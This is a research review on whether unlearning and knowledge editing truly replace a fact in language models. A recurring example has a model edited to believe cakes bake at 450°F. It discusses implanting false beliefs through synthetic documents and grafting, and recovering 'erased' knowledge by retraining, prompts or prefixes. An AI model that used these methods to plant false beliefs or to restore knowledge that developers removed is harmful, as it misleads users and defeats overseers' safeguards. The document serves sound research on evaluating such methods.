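Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula, such as one with four clauses of four variables each. The network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some neurons in the first layer have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so a person can read the clause from the weight table. Other neurons suppress false yes answers when some variables are true but no clause is complete.

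The researchers treated one or two clauses as the knowledge to remove and tried three methods:

- Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- A task vector. They trained a copy further on the clause, took the resulting change in the weights and subtracted it from the original network.
- Distillation, in which a new network with random weights learns to imitate the original on data without the clause.

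They tuned each method until the network recognised no examples of the erased clause but still recognised those of the other clauses. They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs. The table gives the share of networks that came to recognise at least 80% of the erased clause's examples, and the median number of epochs this took.

| Method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
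|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7 epochs) | 46% (37) | 100% (9) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 83% (14) | 100% (10) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

The weights account for much of the difference. After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, the weights that encoded the clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. In the distilled networks, these weights were unrelated to the original weights.

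Training on other clauses can bring back the erased one because the clauses share neurons. One neuron may help detect several clauses, so erasing one clause disturbs weights that the others also use. Kodama and colleagues suggest that training on the remaining clauses pushes these shared weights back towards their original state, which also restores the erased clause.

To test this, they compared the change made by retraining with the change that would exactly undo the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they calculated how much of the retraining change lay along the same line. When they retrained on unrelated clauses after task-vector erasure, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00. Random changes would average about 0.4 for clauses of four variables and 0.3 for clauses of eight, so random drift is a poor explanation.

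The measure still overstates the evidence that retraining reversed the erasure. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. The weight changes from erasure and retraining would then lie along the same line whether or not one reversed the other, and the measure doesn't distinguish between opposite directions on that line. The return of the clause in many networks is better evidence that retraining moved the weights in the right direction.

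The distilled networks are close to networks that never learned the clause, because they started from random weights and were trained without it. They did not recover it when trained on other clauses, which makes the recoveries in the first two rows more convincing. But they also failed to learn it when the training data included it with the other clauses. A network can therefore resist relearning because its existing structure has little room for the clause, so resistance alone doesn't prove that a method removed it.

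### Identical answers from different histories

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested in two domains whether a model that had once known something could become equivalent to one that never had, just by copying the second model's answers.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Once-capable model learned | English and Korean, about a billion tokens of each | All four operations |
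| Never-taught model learned | English only | Addition and subtraction |

The once-capable model and a network with random weights were each trained to give the same probabilities as the never-taught model, including on Korean text or on multiplication and division. Both ended up giving almost the same answers as the never-taught model.

The researchers then taught all the models the missing skill for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens in the language case. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, so that a poor choice of rate couldn't make a model look resistant to relearning. At every rate, the model that once had the skill learned it much faster than the never-taught model. The copy that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the never-taught model.

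The once-capable copy and the fresh copy had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference must come from what was in the weights beforehand. This limits what the retraining standard can establish from answers alone, because a model can match the ideal reference's answers almost perfectly and still retain much that the reference never learned.

In practice nobody has the ideal reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues also applied standard unlearning methods to a model that had the skill and distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh network again relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned one, though the benefit was smaller where the unlearning had worked badly.

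Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard and β scales the noise. A larger α slowed relearning but meant the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter model, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model on too little data.

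In the cake example, distilling the edited model into a fresh student network would remove any knowledge that never shows in the edited model's answers. It wouldn't complete a partial replacement, because the student also learns any traces of the old fact that do show. If the teacher gives 350°F a probability of 1%, or still bases its safety advice on that temperature, the student will learn to do the same.

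Another approach is to decide in advance where the model will store the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers what a model learns from chosen text into designated weights during pretraining, so that developers can remove those weights later. In an artificial bilingual setting, little of the knowledge leaked into other weights, and the removed knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning. Such a model would be useful for checking a test for erasure, which should find almost none of the removed knowledge in it.

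### When the new fact goes in

Controlled training can also show whether a belief looks different because of its content or because of when the model learned it. Nutter and colleagues developed a method called grafting, which trains the SDF update Δ on the base model and then adds it to the finished assistant:

assistant + Δ = base + Δ + (assistant − base)

The right-hand side is the base model with the new belief, plus the changes from assistant training. Grafting therefore approximates teaching the model the belief first and then training it as an assistant.

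They used this to install five false facts in Qwen3-14B. The table compares the graft with SDF applied to the finished assistant and stopped once it produced about the same level of belief. The last column is the gap, in percentage points, between the model's belief in real entities and its belief in invented ones that were absent from its training data.

| Model | Belief in the false facts | Average capability | Gap between real and invented |
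|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Updates that produced similar levels of belief did very different amounts of damage. In a series of OLMo-3-32B checkpoints, an update learned before instruction training began preserved nearly all of the gap on the final model, while updates learned at any later stage reduced it by 23 to 30 points.

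If an SDF model treats 450°F differently from other facts, installing the same belief as a graft would help show whether late training is the cause. It wouldn't show whether the model still stores 350°F, which these experiments didn't test.

### From deleted rules to a competing fact

Two differences make it hard to apply the grammar results to a pretrained fact. First, the grammar's rules combine to build every sequence, whereas a cake's baking temperature is a separate fact that most text doesn't involve. Second, deleting a rule leaves the model with other expansions it already knew, while overwriting a fact gives it a new answer that contradicts the old one.

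*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* deals with the first difference, because its small transformers learned separate facts about invented people. The researchers split the possible answers, such as home towns, in half and taught the model about new people whose answers all came from one half. Questions about home towns resemble each other, so learning the new answers shifted the hidden vectors for all of them in the same direction. This made old answers from the other half less likely to be chosen.

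Subtracting this common shift from the model's output scores removed the sudden collapse in recall and left only a slow decline, caused by changes specific to each fact. Here too, the model lost access to the facts quickly and lost their content more slowly.

They found something similar in a pretrained model with a billion parameters. After the model was trained on real products, its recall of old facts never recovered by itself, but removing the strongest direction from each weight update brought most of them back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The procedure reuses part of the pretrained weights, which could restore lost information. However, the repaired model recalled more old facts than the model had during training when its accuracy on new facts was the same, so the procedure didn't simply return it to an earlier stage of training.

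For the cake model, this suggests checking other oven temperatures. If the temperatures for biscuits and roast chicken have also become harder to recall, part of the loss of 350°F may come from a general shift towards the answers in the synthetic documents.

None of those old facts directly conflicted with a new one. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing such a conflict in a smaller experiment, where they changed all the rules at one level of the grammar. The model soon lost the ability to use that level and those above it, then relearned them one by one, much more slowly. They measured only how well the model used the new rules, so their results don't show what remained of the old ones.

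Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on the order of 2,048 entities around three separate circles, then used ROME to give it competing answers about which entities are next to each other. Moving a single answer by one place lowered accuracy by about 2 points on a circle the edit was not meant to affect, while moving it by two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points. In Llama 3 8B, edits to the order of the months also harmed general reasoning more the further they moved the answer. An old answer may therefore be missing after an edit because the structure around it has collapsed, which is more likely when the new answer is far from the old one.

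The closest material for a full test comes from *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which describes biographies of 1,000 invented people. The biographies give two conflicting values for a person's university or employer, and a clean version removes one of the two. An experimenter could teach one model the two employers in sequence and use a second model, trained on the clean version, as a reference that never learned the first employer. A third model could learn the second employer under a strong penalty for moving away from its earlier weights, so it would probably still hold the first. A test that can't distinguish this third model from the reference is too weak to show that 350°F has gone.

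## Whether complete replacement is a coherent goal

A test can show that 450°F has completely replaced 350°F only if "completely" has a definite meaning, which is doubtful for several reasons. A network may store a fact in many places, and facts that nobody changed may still imply the old answer. No accepted rule determines which other beliefs should change with a new fact, and a language model may not have definite beliefs at all. These objections rule out some versions of the goal, but not all.

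### Redundant storage

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layer where the model stores the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore method to estimate which MLP layers carried each fact. Many facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model.

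The researchers then made ROME edits at different layers and measured how much of the possible improvement each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the estimate of where the model stored the fact raised this only to 94.8%. The estimate also poorly predicted where an edit would best lower the probability of the true answer.

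Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the layers holding the original answer have changed. However, the restoring method measures where activations carry information about the answer, and the weights that store it may be elsewhere.

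McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found another kind of redundancy. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts it could complete correctly. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score without further training.

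Backup routes complicate the definition of suppression, which refers to whatever produced the original answer. A backup that contributes only when the main route fails may have played no part in producing 350°F before the edit. An edit could remove the main route and leave a model that still answers 350°F through the backup.

Layers commonly oppose each other in unedited models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern began to appear about a fifth of the way through pretraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurred most often on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

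Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers oppose unsuitable ones. If so, an unedited model answering a question about meringues might add 350°F as a candidate in one layer and oppose it in the next. Opposition to 350°F in an edited model is therefore informative only when compared with opposition to other wrong answers. GPT-2 models don't show this pattern, so findings about opposition in GPT-2 XL may not apply to newer models.

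Facts also share weights, as the clauses did in Kodama and colleagues' logical networks, so removing everything that supports one fact would disturb others.

Complete replacement is a coherent goal, though it is hard to achieve and verify because models store a fact in several places, in weights that also serve other facts. A model trained on 450°F from the start would store the fact that way too, and it would still have learned 450°F. But the evidence rules out defining replacement as swapping the contents of one location.

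### What has to change with the fact

The old answer can also follow from facts outside the edit. Yoon and colleagues raise this problem for forgetting by asking whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. In the cake example, the old answer still follows from the facts about moderate ovens described earlier. The edit doesn't determine whether a consistent model that keeps 450°F would treat cakes as needing a hot oven or treat "moderate" as meaning something hotter than people thought.

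An edit sets one of a model's beliefs but leaves open how the others should adjust. Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on editing inherits this unsolved problem. One classical approach is to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, but philosophers have not agreed on how to choose them. W. V. Quine argued that people test their beliefs against evidence together, as a connected web, so they can keep almost any belief by changing enough of the others.

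The problem is severe for the false law of gravity. Under the real inverse square law, the length of a planet's year grows with its distance from the Sun to the power of 3/2. Under an inverse cube law, for circular orbits, it grows with the square of the distance. Suppose someone adjusts the strength of gravity so that Earth's year stays the same. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun, so its year would be:

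- inverse square: 1.52^(3/2) ≈ 1.9 Earth years
- inverse cube: 1.52² ≈ 2.3 Earth years

Astronomers observe that Mars takes 1.9 years to orbit the Sun. A model that accepts the new inverse cube law of gravity has to reject this observation, Mars's distance from the Sun, or some part of the physics connecting force to motion. It would also need to explain why the solar system still exists, because circular orbits under an inverse cube law are unstable and a small disturbance would send a planet spiralling inward or outward.

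Even here, part of the goal is well defined. Under the new law, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the real law. This is true however the model resolves the conflict over Mars. A workable definition of replacement could therefore require only the changes that all reasonable ways of accepting the new fact share.

For the cake, this common core covers most of what people would want to test. The default setting on a smart oven and advice about burns should both change. But it is unclear what else should change, because "cakes bake at 450°F" can describe what bakers do or what works. In reality, a cake in such a hot oven tends to brown before its middle has set. If only bakers' habits had changed, this would still be true and they would ruin many cakes. If 450°F gave the best results, something about batter or heat would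 have to be different. Unlike the oven's default setting, the model's account of browning should change only on this second reading.

Some edits have hardly any core of clear consequences beyond the claim itself. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether this would mean that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. People would struggle to list the consequences, so they could hardly agree on how to test whether the model had drawn them.

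### A world with known rules

To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on them. In this world, some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences then gave the probability that each claim should have after an edit. For occupations, this was

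P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended.

Suppose the text states 20 times that someone attended school A, and B is the only alternative. The Bayesian model starts by giving each school a count of 1. If an edit counts as n new statements in favour of B, then

P(B) = (1 + n) / (22 + n)

and raising this to 95% takes n = 398. If 60% of B's former students are politicians but only 10% of A's are, the probability that this person is a politician should become 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%.

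An ordinary edit request doesn't include n, so it doesn't specify how sure the model should become. Even the ideal reasoner in this example keeps a 5% probability for school A, so a model can revise its beliefs perfectly and still give the original answer some probability.

The transformer fell far short of the ideal. It always gave the new answer on the edited sentence, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, its accuracy on that question fell from 97% before editing to 1% afterwards. In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference.

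The model was small and did not appear to have learned the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so its failure is weak evidence about large models. The experiment is more useful for showing that replacement can be a definite goal once someone specifies how facts depend on each other. Nobody has specified this for everything a large model learned in pretraining.

### Whether there is a belief to replace

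Language models learn from many authors who disagree with each other. Some researchers therefore think a model simulates people with beliefs and has none of its own. An edited model might answer 450°F as an assistant and 350°F when it writes as a 1950s cookbook author. On the simulation view, the edit changed what the assistant character believes, so the cookbook author's answer need not mean the edit failed.

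Hase and colleagues also consider the view that a model is like a database. On this view, the people who built the model are responsible for its contradictions, and there is no reason to expect one changed entry to update the others. Both views have some merit, but developers also train assistants to give truthful and consistent answers, which moves them towards a single set of beliefs, though how far is unknown. If an edit fails to spread to related facts, the cause may be the editing method, a general lack of consistency in the model, or the model's tendency to imitate authors who contradict each other.

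Degrees of belief add a further complication because a model could express the same confidence in two ways. It could express 80% confidence by giving the answer "450°F" a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to the sentence "450°F, but I'm only 80% sure." An edit that raises the probability of the number may leave the stated doubt unchanged.

The gravity model is an example of indefinite belief. It applied the inverse cube law but rejected it under criticism, so there is no good yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the law. But if a model uses 350°F in recipes and budgets and defends it under criticism, saying that it believes 350°F is a useful summary of what it does.

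### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Another difficulty is that unedited models hold facts they often can't produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, examined 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They separated two conditions:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It can do this by completing the sentence or by answering a question, and one success is enough.
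- A model *knows* a fact if it answers all four questions about it without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

In each case, more than half of the model's gradable answers to a question had to be correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the leading models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Even with reasoning, there were 11% to 12% that they encoded but could not recall.

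Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read. But without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

The definitions account for some of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. The passage might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Another result supports their interpretation. Models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the original text, but not when they could choose from a list, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

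If an unedited model can store a fact that it can't recall, then failure to recall an overwritten fact isn't enough to show that the edit suppressed it. An experimenter has to show that the edit made the original answer, 350°F, harder to recall. One way is to compare overwritten facts with unedited facts that were equally easy to recall before the edit. If the model can recall 40% of the overwritten facts only after reading an original passage, compared with 10% of the unedited facts, the 30-point difference is evidence of suppression.

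Reasoning might also help to distinguish the two cases. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. In Slocum and colleagues' SDF model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts. However, a new answer competed with the original one in their study, so the difference between the results may reflect competition as much as replacement.

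Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human memory. In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, people who saw an event and later received a misleading detail were worse at choosing between the true detail and the misleading one than people who had received no false information. Loftus argued that the misleading information had altered the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, replied that the test didn't show this. Suppose a man in a series of slides holds a hammer, and a later text calls it a screwdriver. If 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest guess, a group that never read about a screwdriver will score 70%. In a misled group, half of those with no memory of the tool might choose the screwdriver because they read about it, while the other half still guess. The score then falls to 55%, although no memory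 has changed. Other people may remember both tools and trust the text. The modified test removed both problems by replacing the screwdriver with a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the text. Misled people should then have done worse only if their memory of the hammer was impaired, and they did about as well as the others. This is good evidence that the original memory usually survived, though a choice between two tools may be too easy to reveal partial damage. A version for the cake model would offer 350°F and 325°F but not 450°F. It would test whether the model's original memory survives, but not whether the model treats that memory as true.

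### Matching a retrained model

Under the retraining standard, an edited model should behave like a reference model trained on the new fact from the start. This standard avoids the need for a theory of belief revision, because the reference model's answers determine what follows from 450°F. The edited model also has to be only as consistent as the reference model, which has the inconsistencies of an ordinary trained model.

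The standard also applies to wider abilities that a model gained from the removed data. Yoon and colleagues point out that a properly unlearned model should lose these abilities to the extent that the retrained model lacks them. In the cake example, the model might have learned a rule for estimating baking times from recipes at 350°F. That rule would have to change if the retrained model had learned a different one.

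The most serious objection is that someone has to write the new training data. To replace the law of gravity, the writers would need to rewrite astronomy textbooks, and each textbook would have to give a length for the year on Mars. The writers would therefore have to make the choices that belief revision left open. Different writers would produce different reference models, and the edited model couldn't match them all.

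This is manageable for the cake because most authors would rewrite most recipes in the same way. Researchers could commission several versions of the corpus, train a small reference model on each, and require the edited model to differ from the reference models no more than they differ from each other. If the reference models gave widely different answers to a question, that would show that the question has no settled answer. For gravity, their answers might differ on almost everything except the law itself.

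A weaker objection is that the definition is too expensive to apply directly. Yoon and colleagues reply that such a definition can still be correct. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model, if they state what it does and doesn't approximate.

Under this standard, a model can count as having replaced the fact even if someone can still extract 350°F from it, as long as 350°F is about as easy to extract from the reference model. That could happen if the new corpus mentions 350°F as an abandoned custom. The result also depends on whether researchers compare only answers or also relearning speed, which differed sharply between Lee and colleagues' otherwise matched models.

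### Degrees of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree. They draw partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it reliably predicts its behaviour. On this view, a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F to the extent that attributing this belief to it predicts what it will do across many situations. The model can hold the belief to a considerable extent even if its weights contain no sentence stating it.

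This fits the scattered storage of facts and the mixed behaviour of the gravity model. It also allows inferences far from the original claim to count as evidence. For example, the implanted law of gravity changed a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

But a graded account may never justify the word "replaced". Belief depth has several dimensions, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. For example, it is unclear whether a model that applies the law in every calculation but rejects it under criticism is closer to replacement than one that defends the law but rarely applies it. The account also measures how much of a role the new answer has gained, which can increase while the old answer keeps a role.

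The best reply is to compare the edited fact on each dimension with the range for unedited facts that are about as familiar, rather than look for a single score. A researcher can test the original answer as well as the new one. If the new answer, 450°F, falls within the normal range on every dimension and the original, 350°F, behaves like other known falsehoods, "replaced" is a reasonable description. If the results differ across dimensions, reporting the differences is more informative than giving a verdict. On Dennett's view, there need not be a hidden fact about what the model really believes that would resolve them.

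This account allows the old answer to remain extractable. A researcher might recover 350°F from the activations with a decoder, but that would not affect how the model handles baking, budgeting or debate tasks. The case is harder if a short prefix makes the model treat 350°F as true in all its tasks. Whether this lowers the model's belief depth depends on whether the researcher counts the prefix as a normal challenge to a belief or as an intervention that changes the model.

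### Conditions on a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, focus on what happens inside the model. They propose four conditions that a pattern of activations should meet before researchers treat it as a representation of belief:

- **Accuracy.** It classes statements correctly on subjects where the model very likely has true beliefs.
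- **Coherence.** It gives compatible results for logically related statements and for different wordings of the same claim.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output.

All four criteria come in degrees, and meeting only one can be misleading. One probe, trained for accuracy on common facts, scored over 80% on them. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone can also mislead, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent.

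Testing the condition of use requires an intervention. In their example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain, and the researcher changes the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that belief. For the cake, a researcher could make "cakes bake at 450°F" register as false and see whether the model's code for a smart oven changes.

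The accuracy condition applies to the representation across a suitable set of facts, so individual beliefs, including an implanted one, can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language. An interpreter begins with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and can identify the stranger's mistakes later.

A better objection is that these conditions describe a model at one moment, whereas replacement is a change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no conditions for how beliefs should develop during training, because they consider the methods too immature. One study also provides some evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences. A probe that classifies 350°F as false in one type of sentence might therefore be unreliable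 in another.

Researchers can address the problem of time by applying the conditions separately to the original model and the edited one, checking the probe again after the edit. The fact has been replaced if the representation that passes these checks classes 350°F as true before the edit and false afterwards, does the reverse for 450°F, and guides the output in both models. If nothing in the model meets the conditions well enough, it isn't useful to talk about replaced beliefs, and researchers should limit their claim to the model's answers.

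By these conditions, extracting 350°F doesn't count against replacement if the model represents it as false. The temperature could be as easy to decode as any other common misconception. The original belief has survived if the model still represents the extracted answer as true and that representation guides some of its decisions.

### Tests and a budget

A more practical account makes replacement relative to a stated set of tests and a limit on effort. Let c be the effort a particular method needs to make the edited model use 350°F as true. Let c₀ be the effort it needs to do the same with a misconception that the model knows about but has never believed. The model passes if, for every method in the set, either

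c > budget, or c is not clearly less than c₀

The budget might be 10,000 prompts, a prefix of 16 vectors or 100 steps of fine-tuning. The second condition applies the comparison suggested earlier for prefixes to every method. The model still passes if 80 steps of fine-tuning bring back 350°F and an ordinary misconception takes 85, but it fails if 350°F comes back after five steps.

One objection is that the verdict depends on which tests the researcher thinks to run. A model could count as having replaced a fact until someone invents a better prompt, even though nothing in the network has changed. A researcher could also choose easy tests. ROME edits would pass if tested only on the prompts used to make them, yet the masks and prefixes described earlier reverse most of those edits.

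However, any workable definition has to limit the effort spent trying to recover the old answer. With enough training, any capable model will output that cakes bake at 350°F, even one that had never learned it. Every model would therefore fail a definition that required the old answer to be unrecoverable however much effort was spent. Cryptographers accept a similar limit when they call a cipher secure against an attacker with a certain amount of computing power.

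Stating the tests also answers much of the complaint that verdicts change. The claim that 450°F withstood 10,000 prompts and 100 training steps remains true after someone invents a stronger test. The new test shows only that the result is less general than people might have hoped. Readers can also see whether the original tests were too easy.

This account explicitly allows a fact to count as replaced even if the old answer can still be extracted by a method outside the set or by one that exceeds the budget. For a recipe service, a budget that covers ordinary prompts and routine fine-tuning may be enough. A researcher studying whether a model acts on a false belief also needs internal tests, because a hidden 350°F could affect the experiment without appearing in an answer.
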